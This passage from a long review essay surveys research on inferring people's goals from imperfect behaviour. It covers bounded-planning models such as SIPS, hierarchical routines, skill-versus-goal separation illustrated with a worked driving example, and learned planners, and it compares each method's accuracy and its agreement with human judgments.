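The walk that favours popular links has no goals, values or routines, and it does almost as well as West and Leskovec's carefully designed features. Its results aren't directly comparable with Cundy and Filan's 66 per cent, because the walks and Gretel also used the number of clicks remaining, which an observer wouldn't normally know. With this information, even a plain random walk was right 67 per cent of the time on paths of six articles. Still, knowing which links people tend to click evidently helps a lot, and some of BIHRL's improvement may come from this kind of knowledge, since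 it took its routines from the most visited pages.

Other findings from the game fit the idea of routines better. West and Leskovec looked at the last three articles on each path and found that, in 12 of 14 subject categories, players most often approached the target through articles in the same category. Overhead, the number of extra clicks as a share of the shortest path, was 12 per cent above the category average in these games and 18 per cent below average in games with the most popular endings that crossed between categories. Players apparently preferred an approach that was easy to think of, even though it tended to take longer. However, this is evidence for simple ways of searching in general, not for the particular routines in Cundy and Filan's model.

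The choice of data also made the task easier. Cundy and Filan left out paths on which the player had used the back button, because modelling them correctly would require keeping track of earlier pages. West and Leskovec found that players went back about once every two games, so this removed many of the games in which people visibly corrected themselves. Players also abandoned 54 per cent of games before finishing. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports that players who are about to give up tend to drift further from the target in meaning, and an observer would find it hardest to infer the goal from such paths.

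The players also didn't choose their own targets. The game gave them two random articles and a clear instruction, so the experiment tests whether a program can recover an assigned goal, not whether it could discover what a person wants when nobody has written it down. *Navigating Knowledge* points out that paths in such games don't necessarily represent ordinary reading, in which people mostly open a single page and follow no further links.

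### Larger sets of routines, and routines that change

Cundy and Filan acknowledge that their method for inferring unknown routines wouldn't work on Wikispeedia, because there are about 10²⁷⁶ ways to choose 150 destinations from 4,000 articles, compared with 697 sets of routines in the taxi world. They instead assumed that every Wikispeedia player has the same routines. But a player who knows a lot about chemistry will have different routines from one who knows a lot about football, so the shared set can describe only an average player.

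They suggest that better approximation methods might help, as might strong prior assumptions about which routines people are likely to have. Research on human planning could supply some of these assumptions. For example, an observer could use Solway and colleagues' results to favour routines that lead to bottlenecks, which would rule out most of the possible sets of routines before the observer had seen any trips.

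Nobody seems to have published a larger version of BIHRL or an independent repeat of its experiments. Methods for learning options from demonstrations have developed further, but mostly with a different aim. In *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022) learn a hierarchical policy from demonstrations without marked boundaries between subtasks. They use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which option was running at each moment and adjusting the options to fit those estimates. This avoids searching through every possible set of options. They tested the method on difficult robot control tasks, in which a robot could do well by copying a detour without inferring why the demonstrator took it.

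Another difficulty is that people keep learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that several earlier methods for inferring preferences from imperfect people assume that a person's policy stays the same. BIHRL does too, because it fixes the set of routines and the value of β. Suppose the taxi driver practises the direct route until it reliably costs her 4, and then takes it five times in a row. An observer who knows she has practised would conclude that these trips favour ordinary streets by about 17 to 1. An observer who still thinks the direct route costs her 7 would put the ratio at about 5,900 to 1, because taking such a difficult route would make sense only if the streets near work had very little appeal.

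## Mistakes in the goal, the plan and the action

The taxi driver in Cundy and Filan's model chooses among her routines with some noise, but she knows the value of each routine. People also make mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead. Someone might walk out to the car and let the front door lock behind them with the keys still inside, because they planned only as far as the car and didn't work out the value of being locked out.

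Observers often understand such failures. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues cite an experiment in which 18-month-old infants helped adults whose plans they had seen fail. To give machines a similar ability, the researchers modelled people as boundedly rational planners, who try to reach their goals efficiently but can spend only limited effort on planning.

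### Stopping the search early

The model generates behaviour in five steps, where the sign ~ means that the quantity on the left is a random draw from the distribution on the right:

Goal: g ~ P(g)

Plan: p_t ~ P(p_t | s_t, p_(t−1), g)

Action: a_t ~ P(a_t | s_t, p_t)

State: s_(t+1) ~ P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)

Observation: o_(t+1) ~ P(o_(t+1) | s_(t+1))

The agent keeps one goal g throughout. At each time t it has a plan p_t, which it carries over from the previous step unless that plan has run out or doesn't cover the current state s_t. The agent takes the action in its plan, the world moves to a new state, and the observer sees that state, possibly with small errors. An ordinary MDP policy maps states directly to actions, whereas this agent first forms a plan and makes its mistakes while forming it.

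To form a plan, the agent searches through states it might reach, up to a budget of η states:

η ~ NegativeBinomial(r, q)

After looking at each state, the agent carries on with probability q and otherwise feels like giving up. It stops the r-th time it feels this way. In most of the tests r was 2 and q was 0.95, which gives

P(η = n) = (n + 1) × 0.95^n × 0.05²

The average budget is then 38 states. The agent looks at fewer than ten states about 10 per cent of the time, and at 100 or more about 4 per cent of the time.

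The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* gives each state a score

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to s, and h(s, g) is a heuristic, a quick guess at the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest score next. The noisy version chooses at random, with low scores more likely:

P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / τ)

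This has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, but it governs what the agent thinks about rather than what it does. Suppose two states have scores of 10 and 11. The agent explores the worse state about once in every 22,000 choices when τ is 0.1, and about once in every eight when τ is 0.5. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last state it explored and searches again from there.

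One poor search can therefore produce a run of poor moves, which the Boltzmann rule would treat as separate errors. But only the heuristic carries over from one search to the next, so the model cannot represent a lasting lack of skill, such as turning into every corner too late.

### Inferring the plan along with the goal

An exact calculation of the goal's probability would have to cover everything the observer can't see:

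P(g | observations) ∝ P(g) Σ P(observations, states, actions, plans | g)

The sum covers every possible combination of states, actions and plans, which is far too many to compute exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with a particle filter called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). A particle filter keeps a limited number of hypotheses, called particles, and reweights them after each observation. In SIPS, each particle consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.

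SIPS starts by drawing goals from the prior, giving every particle a weight of 1. At each time step, it checks whether each particle's plan says what to do next. If a plan has run out, SIPS extends it with the same limited, noisy search that it attributes to the agent. The plan then predicts the next state, and SIPS multiplies the particle's weight w by the probability of what the observer actually saw:

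w ← w × P(o | s)

The probability of a goal is the total weight of its particles divided by the total weight of all particles. In the maze tests, the observation model used a standard deviation of 0.25 squares for errors in the agent's position. A particle whose predicted position is one square off therefore keeps only exp(−8), or about 1/3,000, of the weight of a particle that predicts the position exactly.

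When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, SIPS resamples, copying heavy particles and dropping light ones. This can eliminate the right goal if the agent does something odd early on. To bring it back, SIPS can propose a new goal close to the agent's current position, or replan from around the point where a particle's prediction went wrong. It accepts or rejects each proposal based partly on how well it explains the observations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found these extra moves necessary for handling badly mistaken behaviour, but left them out of their accuracy tests because they are hard to tune and can slow the program.

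The assumption that people plan only a little way ahead also reduces the computation the observer has to do. Bayesian IRL has to solve the whole task for every candidate goal before it can interpret the first action, whereas SIPS plans further only when the agent goes past the end of a particle's plan.

### Wasting the only key

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on Doors, Keys and Gems, a maze game like the one in the LIRAS tests but with three gems. Each key works only once, so an agent that uses a key too early can make its gem permanently unreachable.

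In one case, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. It picks up a key and walks past the door to the red gem. It then ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze, uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, and gets stuck.

SIPS's inference was uncertain between the three gems when the agent picked up the key. It ruled out red when the agent walked past the red gem's door, and inferred that blue was the goal when the agent turned towards the first blue door instead of the two keys. It still inferred blue after the key was gone. The heuristic here measured distance through the maze as if the doors were open, so going through the first door counted as progress, and a short search could easily end before it showed that the agent needed another key.

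The Boltzmann model favoured the red gem even after the agent had used the key. Its estimates then stopped changing because the agent could no longer reach any gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried a plan recogniser that compares the length of the agent's route with the shortest route to each goal. It assumes that every goal is still achievable, so after the mistake it again rated all three gems equally likely, although it had already ruled out red. In another of the agent's failed attempts to get the blue gem, the recogniser identified the yellow gem as the goal because it was the only one still within reach.

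Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed 18 people a similar failure. The agent wanted the red gem but used up a key on the first of two doors without collecting the other keys it needed. People recognised red as the goal as soon as the agent opened the door, even though they knew the agent could no longer reach the red gem. At the same moment, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem the agent could reach without a key.

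A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a gem is worth 1, the discount rate is 0.9 and β is 5. The agent can either fetch the other keys, which would get it to the red gem in ten moves, or open the door, which leads to a dead end. For an agent that wants the red gem, fetching the keys has a value of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and opening the door has a value of 0. It therefore opens the door with probability 1 / (1 + exp(5 × 0.35)), or about 0.15. If both actions leave the yellow gem equally far away, an agent that wants yellow opens the door with probability 0.5. So when the agent opens the door, the odds that it wants red rather than yellow fall to less than a third of what they were. After that, every action has a value of 0 for an agent that wants red, so it is no more likely to walk straight towards the red gem than away from it.

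The Boltzmann agent makes random errors in its actions, but it always knows that the door leads to a dead end. People watching the game seem to allow that the agent may not have noticed this.

### How often SIPS found the goal

In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked people to judge the agent's goal at regular points on ten paths, six of them with notable detours or failures. SIPS's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. The sample was very small, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

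One path shows where the difference came from. An agent that wanted the blue gem picked up one key, went on to a door, and then turned back to fetch a second key it had missed. People thought it wanted the yellow gem until it turned back, then switched to blue, and the inferences from SIPS changed in the same way. The Boltzmann model still gave yellow a high probability after that, because under that model the return could be random steps. On this path, the correlation with people's judgments was 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for the Boltzmann model.

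For the accuracy tests, the researchers simulated agents with known goals. The tasks included Dietterich's taxi, the maze, a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and a set of attacks on computer servers. For agents that planned imperfectly, the table shows how often each method ranked the right goal first after three-quarters of the agent's path.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann model | Boltzmann model, given the visited states in advance | Plan recogniser |
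|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Block words | 5 | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Server attacks | 20 | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than chance on the maze and the server attacks because it couldn't finish its calculations. It beat SIPS on the taxi task, which was small enough for it to solve. The plan recogniser was the most accurate on all four tasks, but it took about 330 seconds per step on the server attacks, compared with 27 for SIPS.

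Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that most of these tasks don't allow irreversible failure, so the table doesn't test the main advantage of SIPS. But the simulated agents used the planning model that SIPS assumes, with the same settings, much as Cundy and Filan simulated drivers using their own model. Even with this help, SIPS found the goal less often than a method with a much simpler account of mistakes. The table is good evidence that SIPS is fast, but not that its account of mistakes makes it more accurate.

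The researchers also gave goals to five people, who each played 15 rounds of the maze game and 15 of the block game. After three-quarters of a path, SIPS ranked the right goal first in 79 per cent of cases in the maze (33 per cent by chance) and 73 per cent in the block game (20 per cent by chance). This is a better test, because nobody had programmed the players to plan the way SIPS models planning. But players could stop when they could no longer reach the goal, and the program recorded a sequence once they had reached it, so the data may contain few or no complete failures.

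SIPS did much worse with simulated agents that were bad at judging their progress. Some agents in the block game used a heuristic that only counted how many parts of the goal were still missing. Their behaviour was very erratic, and SIPS ranked the right word first only 37 per cent of the time, even when it assumed they used this heuristic. So an exact model of how someone misjudges a task may not be enough to reveal what they are trying to do.

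### Confused goals and slips of action

Limited planning can't explain every mistake. A person may pick up the wrong block by accident, or misspell a word while knowing which word they want. Alanqary and colleagues therefore added errors to the steps before and after planning.

In their model, the agent has an original goal g₀, which the observer wants to infer, and a current goal g_t, which can temporarily differ from it:

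g_t ~ P(g_t | g_(t−1), g₀)

At each step, the agent has probability ε_g of mistaking its goal for a similar one or, if it has already done so, of returning to the original. In the block game, the mistaken goal is the same word with its letters in a different order. The best-fitting value of ε_g was 0.2, so a mistake lasts five steps on average. The agent then uses the limited search from the 2020 model to plan for its current goal.

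The last addition is a slip of action. The agent takes its planned action with probability 1 − ε_a, and otherwise takes one of the other available actions at random. The best-fitting value of ε_a was 0.05 in both games, so with five available actions, each of the four unplanned ones has a probability of 0.0125.

These kinds of mistake produce different behaviour. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. A slip is a reasonable explanation if the person turns back after one step, but a bad plan is much more likely if they reach the bus stop. Under the model, ten particular wrong steps in a row have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ if each is a separate slip, whereas a single search that ended too early could explain all ten.

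In the block game, one agent wanted to spell "pear" but stacked "paer", then corrected it. Both people and the full model identified the goal as soon as all four letters were in the tower, and remained confident while the agent rearranged them. The Boltzmann model rated words such as "reap" as more likely, because it takes fewer moves to get from "paer" to "reap" than to "pear". It could not represent an agent that was trying to spell "pear" and briefly believed it had succeeded.

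### Taking out one kind of mistake at a time

Alanqary and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether all three kinds of mistake were needed to explain how people judge goals. In the first, participants watched 16 paths through the maze, some with no mistakes and others with wasted keys, slips or backtracking. The researchers left out confused goals here because the goals were so simple. In the second, participants watched ten of 16 block-stacking sequences, which included misspellings, bad plans and slips, and chose among five words. The analysis covered 18 of 20 people in the first experiment and 27 of 32 in the second.

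The full model's estimates correlated with average human judgments at 0.87 and 0.86. The researchers compared it with the Boltzmann model and with versions that each lacked one kind of mistake.

In the maze, the full model had the highest correlation overall, on paths with wasted keys, and on paths with backtracking. On paths with slips, it did slightly worse than the two models in which only actions go wrong, but those models did much worse on bad plans. The version without slips did much worse on paths with slips.

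The results of the block game were less clear. The full model was again the best overall and on misspellings, but other models fitted slightly better on bad plans and on slips, and the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on bad plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this was because the bad plans were so short that the agent had to undo only one or two actions, which random noise could easily explain. So whether a model places errors in the plan or in the action matters mainly when a bad plan lasts long enough to look different from a couple of slips.

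The researchers also asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two sequences they saw. When there was a mistake, 81 per cent noticed it in the maze and 70 per cent in the block game. But participants correctly identified slips of action only 20 per cent of the time. People may therefore be able to infer a goal despite a mistake, even when they cannot say what went wrong.

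### Matching human judgments and finding true goals

Like the LIRAS tests, the 2021 experiments measure how well the model agrees with human observers, not how well it infers what someone really wants. Alanqary and colleagues chose the model's parameters to maximise its agreement with the participants. The researchers also designed the mistakes, so the agent's "true" goal was whichever one they had in mind when they wrote the sequence.

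The main evidence on whether the model recovers the goals of real people is still the pilot data from five players in 2020. A model that judges goals more as people do does not necessarily find the true goal more often. The plan recogniser found more of the simulated agents' goals than SIPS did, although its estimates changed less like a human observer's when an agent turned back or failed.

Later results from the block game suggest that making a model more like a human observer can make it less accurate. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) varied how many hypotheses a version of SIPS could keep at once. It resembled people most closely with two hypotheses, when it gave the true word an average probability of 0.153. With ten, that probability rose to 0.183, but the model resembled people slightly less. These differences are small, but they are a reason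 to report accuracy and similarity to people separately.

### From five goals to several hundred

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledged two limitations of their 2020 model that matter for hierarchical planning. The observer had to choose from a finite list of goals, and the list contained only final goals, not subgoals. The agent might pick up a key on the way to a gem, but its plan was a sequence of single actions, with no separate layer in which getting the key was a task. They suggested representing goals and plans as programs or grammars with several levels, and cited Cundy and Filan's work as an example.

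The 2024 study mostly addresses the first limitation. Participants watched an agent stack blocks and could guess any English word of three to eight letters. The blocks allowed between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the set. The new version of SIPS uses statistics about which letters tend to follow each other to generate words that would complete what the agent has already built, instead of considering every possible word. It then uses inverse planning to discard words that don't fit the agent's actions. For instance, if the agent builds "ink", "pink" is an obvious guess. But if the agent then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to take the T off again.

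The study recruited 100 people and measured how much the model's guesses overlapped with theirs, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). If people were split evenly between two words and a model guessed only one of them, the score would be 1/3. The best version of the model scored 0.35, compared with 0.31 for a calculation over every word and 0.30 to 0.32 for word completion without inverse planning. Two halves of the human participants overlapped by 0.44, so the model still missed some of what people have in common. For example, people were slower to abandon a wrong word when the agent's first moves had suggested it.

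The researchers also changed their model of the agent. It now uses a search with a fixed budget to estimate the cost of reaching the goal through each available action, then chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule. The new model drops the random budget and the noisy search. When the researchers tried A* in this model, it matched people slightly less well than a simpler search that spreads evenly in all directions. They suggest that people may not simulate the details of another person's search when there are many possible goals. If so, the success of the 2020 model doesn't show that people attribute that particular kind of search to each other. In the new model, an agent with a small budget can still overlook a dead end, but one unlucky search no longer commits it to a long run of bad moves.

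SIPS has also become much faster. In 2020, it took about 0.9 seconds per step in the maze. Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Research Statement*, reports that it can process 10 to 75 actions per second, and that the open-ended version can take as little as 0.08 seconds per action.

### Beliefs, instructions and watching other people

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a variant of SIPS to infer an agent's goal together with facts about the world that the agent knows and the observer doesn't. The method starts with every combination of goal and possible world, and reweights them after every action. But it assumes that the agent knows everything about its surroundings, so it can't attribute a failure to a false belief.

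*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) adds spoken or written instructions as evidence of a person's goal. In an example from Zhi-Xuan's research statement, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". An assistant that saw the plates can infer that the person wants three of each. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to give that instruction under each possible plan, and inverse planning combines this with the evidence from the person's actions. According to the research statement, the system identified goals 2.5 times as accurately as GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images as well as text.

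Two more recent studies look at how people use goal inference while pursuing their own goals. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), players searched for treasure and could accept a small penalty to watch another player who knew where to find what they needed. A model that weighed this penalty against the likely benefit predicted how long people would watch, with a correlation of 0.83. People watched for slightly longer than the model predicted. Ying and colleagues suggest that people may have allowed for the chance that the other player's last move was a mistake, and waited for another move or two to check. The model of the other player included only Boltzmann noise in the actions, with no random search budget.

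*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses SIPS to calculate the other player's likely goals and beliefs in a similar game. The researchers set the parameters in advance, without fitting them to human behaviour, and used the same values in all four experiments. This removes one weakness of the 2021 study, in which a good fit could partly reflect the choice of parameters. However, the 2026 paper still tests how people learn from others, not how accurately a machine can infer what a person wants.

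Better-chosen tasks could also help distinguish between explanations of behaviour. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for environments that reveal the most about the hidden parameters of a person's planning. In a maze with no dead ends, for example, someone who plans three steps ahead may behave exactly like someone who plans thirty, so an observer would learn little about how far ahead either one plans.

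The second limitation from 2020, the lack of a hierarchy of goals, remains largely unsolved. In the block game, the observer uses partly built words to infer the final word, but does not infer the layers of the plan that led to it. The method for suggesting words also depends on the statistics of English spelling, which would not help an observer infer why someone has walked into a kitchen. *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, Zhi-Xuan's 2025 research proposal, still listed open-ended goal inference across domains as a paper to be written, and included inferring subtasks among the abilities that future assistants would need.

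## Separating poor skill from different goals

Unlike the brief mistakes that Zhi-Xuan, Alanqary and their colleagues modelled, poor skill persists. A driver who can't hold a racing line today probably won't hold it tomorrow, whatever his goal. This steady failure looks like a preference to an observer who has seen only one race. An observer who has seen him drive for many purposes has a better chance of interpreting it correctly, because his goals change between drives while his steering stays much the same.

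### One skill under many goals

A model can represent skill, or how reliably a person carries out a chosen subgoal, as a parameter σ that keeps its value while the goal g changes. For a set of drives with goals g₁, g₂ and so on, the likelihood is

P(drives | σ, goals) = Π P(drive i | g_i, σ)

Each drive has its own goal, but the same σ appears in every factor, so each drive provides some evidence about how to interpret the others. To infer the goal of one particular drive, the observer averages over the possible levels of skill, weighted by what the other drives have shown:

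P(g | all drives) ∝ P(g) Σ P(this drive | g, σ) P(σ | other drives)

In the 2020 exchange, Steiner suspected that an observer could learn that he would control the car poorly under almost any goal. The simplest explanation of a lost race would then combine this poor control with a simple goal that fit his behaviour. He thought that data from the racing game might be enough, without a machine asking him what he wanted, but he didn't know how varied the data would have to be.

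### Six missed corners out of ten

Suppose a driver either wants to win or is indifferent, and is either skilled or unskilled. The table gives his chance of missing a corner in each case.

| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 0.8 |

He misses six corners out of ten. If each corner is independent and m is the chance of a miss, the likelihood of that record is m⁶ × (1 − m)⁴.

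An observer who takes skill for granted compares only the two numbers in the first column. The likelihood of the record is 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.0000007, if the driver wants to win, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if he is indifferent. The record is therefore about 1,500 times as likely if he is indifferent. Even an observer who began 99 per cent sure that the driver wanted to win would end up about 94 per cent sure that he was indifferent.

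Now suppose the observer doesn't know how skilled the driver is and starts with all four combinations of skill and goal equally likely. The likelihoods for an unskilled driver are 0.0012 if he wants to win and 0.0004 if he is indifferent. Adding the likelihoods for each goal across both skill levels gives a probability of 0.46 that he wants to win, close to the 0.5 the observer started with. From the ten corners, the observer can rule out a skilled driver who is trying to win, but learns very little else about the driver's goal.

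Next, the observer looks at drives on which the driver is known to be trying, where he misses 12 of 20 corners. This record is more than three million times as likely for an unskilled driver as for a skilled one, so only the second column of the table still matters. The probability that he wants to win the race rises to 0.74. The 20 extra corners raise it by eliminating the explanation that he is a good driver who doesn't care, although they contain no direct information about what he wants in the race.

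Twenty more corners of the same race, with the same share of misses, would have raised the probability only to 0.63. Even that increase depends on the small difference between the 0.6 for an unskilled driver who wants to win and the 0.5 for a skilled driver who is indifferent. If both figures were 0.6, the observer could not tell the two drivers apart on this track, however long the race, and would need a different task.

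Steiner hoped the observer would not need drives whose goals are already known. In the example, this can work if the driver's goals vary. Suppose he has ten drives with ten corners each, misses six corners on every drive, and is equally likely to want to win or be indifferent each time. Each drive favours poor skill by about 1.65 to 1, and together they favour it by about 150 to 1. A skilled driver would have driven well at least once unless he was indifferent all ten times, and the chance of that is only 1 in 1,024. The probability that he wanted to win any particular race is again about 0.74.

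So the variety Steiner asked about has to include variety in goals. If the driver never cares about this game, ten races are no more varied than one long race, and the observer must again rely on the difference between 0.5 and 0.6.

### Choices that need little skill

The driver then practises between races. If people who want to win do this with probability 0.7 and indifferent people with probability 0.2, his practising multiplies the odds that he wants to win by 3.5, which raises the probability from 0.74 to 0.91. Without the evidence about his skill, practising would have raised it from 0.46 to 0.75.

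Deciding to practise is strong evidence that a driver wants to win, because an unskilled driver can start a practice session as easily as a skilled one. When an unskilled driver wants to win, each corner he drives typically multiplies the odds in favour of that goal by only about 1.11, so it takes 12 corners to provide as much evidence as one decision to practise. For a skilled driver the factor is about 1.44, and three or four corners are enough. The worse people are at something, the less an observer can learn from their performance about whether they care, and the more the observer has to rely on choices made higher up in the plan. Restarting after a crash or studying a faster player's laps would be other examples of such choices.

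These choices have their own weakness because they depend on what the driver thinks of his own driving. Someone who wants to win but believes he already drives well has little reason to practise. If such people practised with probability 0.2, the observer couldn't use these choices to distinguish them from indifferent drivers. Steiner had listed the ability to judge one's own performance as a separate thing to infer, but the example with four combinations leaves it out.

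The observer also needs a source for the figures of 0.7 and 0.2, presumably knowledge of what keen players usually do. In the same exchange, Zhi-Xuan was optimistic about inference over large sets of goals because people from similar cultures have similar expectations about what goals others have. Zhi-Xuan thought both people and machines would find this inference harder without such shared expectations.

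### A player's mistaken model of the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a system that works in much the same two steps. It learns what is wrong with a person's control on tasks with known goals, then uses this to interpret their behaviour when the goal is unknown. They attribute poor control to mistaken beliefs about what one's actions do. For example, a driver may skid on an icy road because he thinks it is dry and steers appropriately for a dry road.

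The system assumes that the person chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, with values calculated from the person's own beliefs:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Here E is the average over the next states s′ that the person expects under T, their internal model of how the controls work. V replaces the maximum in the usual formula with a smoother version to allow for noise in later choices too. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets T to the true physics and solves for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues instead solve for T on training tasks where the reward is known, and can then use that T to solve for R on a new task.

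The observer has to infer T, the person's beliefs about how the controls work, from the actions the person chooses, because the results of those actions show how the controls really work. A single training task is not enough, because a person who believed that every control led straight to the target would have no reason to prefer one control to another, so that belief could explain any behaviour. Adding tasks with different targets rules out this explanation, because the same beliefs about the controls have to explain the behaviour on every task.

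Another way to narrow down T is to assume that the person expects each control to do something that some control really does. This assumption allows for someone who has confused left and right, but not for someone who expects the car to fly. In simulations on a grid, the recovered beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks, and the assumption helped when the simulated person's beliefs were close to the truth.

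Reddy and colleagues also used simulated people to test whether the method improves the inference of rewards. Standard IRL, which assumed that the people understood the controls, failed to learn their rewards. It learned accurate rewards once it was given the beliefs recovered from other tasks, where the rewards were known. A rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method, which suggests that the tasks with known rewards were important for inferring rewards accurately.

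Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places, each of which served as a training task. The players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The system found that their actions would have been closer to ideal in a slower version of the game.

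To help a player, the system infers where the player expects the lander to go next and substitutes whichever action will take it there under the real physics. The method doesn't require knowing where the player wants to land. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. The lander's average speed fell by 30 per cent, and players' actions rose from 18 a minute to 84, which helped them keep the lander steady.

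The game set the goal in this experiment, so the goal was known independently of the players' behaviour. The players' questionnaire answers also separate goal from skill unusually clearly. Without assistance, players gave average ratings of 6.42 out of 7 for understanding how to complete the task, but only 1.92 for having landed between the flags and 2.75 for the game having carried out their intended actions. With assistance, the last rating rose to 5.25.

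The successful landings are good evidence that the recovered model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. People who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would also have done better in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones take too much computation. An assistant can correct the player's actions in either case. However, the part of the experiment with people tested only this correction, not whether the system could infer a reward it hadn't been given.

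The method also assumes that the player's beliefs stay the same, so it would have to be refitted for someone who is still learning. In tasks with continuous movement, its models of the controls had at most seven adjustable numbers. A model of a real driver's errors would probably need many more, and Reddy and colleagues expect this to require better ways of ruling out false explanations.

### Learning the whole planner

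Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a person turns wants into actions without assuming in advance that mistakes came from wrong beliefs about the controls. They represented the person's planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar enough environments, which corresponds to keeping σ fixed. They call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different habits for different kinds of task.

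Their first method resembles the example with the known drives. The researchers train the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards until it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. They then freeze the network and adjust the reward function on each of 1,000 new tasks until the network's output matches the demonstrator's behaviour. The second method has no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

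The researchers simulated six kinds of demonstrator, each with and without Boltzmann noise in its actions, so they knew the true rewards exactly. The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which some moves failed and sent them sideways. They included an optimal planner, a short-sighted one and two hyperbolic discounters. The overconfident demonstrator was the most like a driver who overrates his control. It underestimated the chance of slipping and so took short, risky routes past squares with bad rewards.

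The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average of 12 demonstrators | Overconfident | Overconfident with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assuming an optimal demonstrator | 67.0 | 87.5 | 7.0 |
| Network assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7 | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| Network that learns the planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
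| Network that learns the planner, no rewards known | 86.4 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Exact planning calculation, no learning of the planner | 71.9 | 97.5 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But the neural network only approximates planning, and when demonstrators had no noise, more accuracy was lost through the approximation than was gained through learning. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation earned 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network trained with known rewards. The exact calculation also beat that network on every other noise-free demonstrator, including the biased ones. Its average is low because it did very badly on some of the noisy ones. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, a machine needs both flexibility and some built-in knowledge of human biases.

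For the overconfident demonstrator, knowing the rewards on 7,000 tasks gave worse results than knowing none of them and assuming that the demonstrator was nearly optimal. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that known goals will solve the problem. Unlike a very bad driver, most of the demonstrators in the study weren't far from optimal, and Shah and colleagues think this is why the second method benefited from starting with an optimal planner.

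The measure of success also lets a machine do well without understanding the demonstrator's detours. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming the demonstrator is optimal works well when the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because a machine that identifies this square can go there and stay. Steiner's driver, however, never reaches first place, so an observer can't identify his goal from where he ends up.

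No driver could provide data on this scale either. The network saw the demonstrator's choice in every square of the grid for each of the 8,000 tasks. In a podcast interview with Filan, who developed BIHRL with Cundy, Shah described the version with known rewards as unrealistic in practice but useful for understanding the idea. Filan thought experimenters could sometimes come close to knowing the rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the same prize, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility, whereas two pounds may not be worth twice as much as one. The observer would then know how much each outcome was worth to the person, at least until the person had too many tickets.

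### Drivers who overlook the ice

Poor driving may also come from not noticing things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans well for the objects he notices and ignores the rest. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may have a lasting tendency to overlook ice, while someone from North Dakota looks out for it. This tendency is different from a lack of control, but like skill, it stays with the driver when the destination changes.

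In the model, the driver chooses a set C of objects to pay attention to, with probability

P(C) ∝ exp( V(C) − |C| + H(C) )

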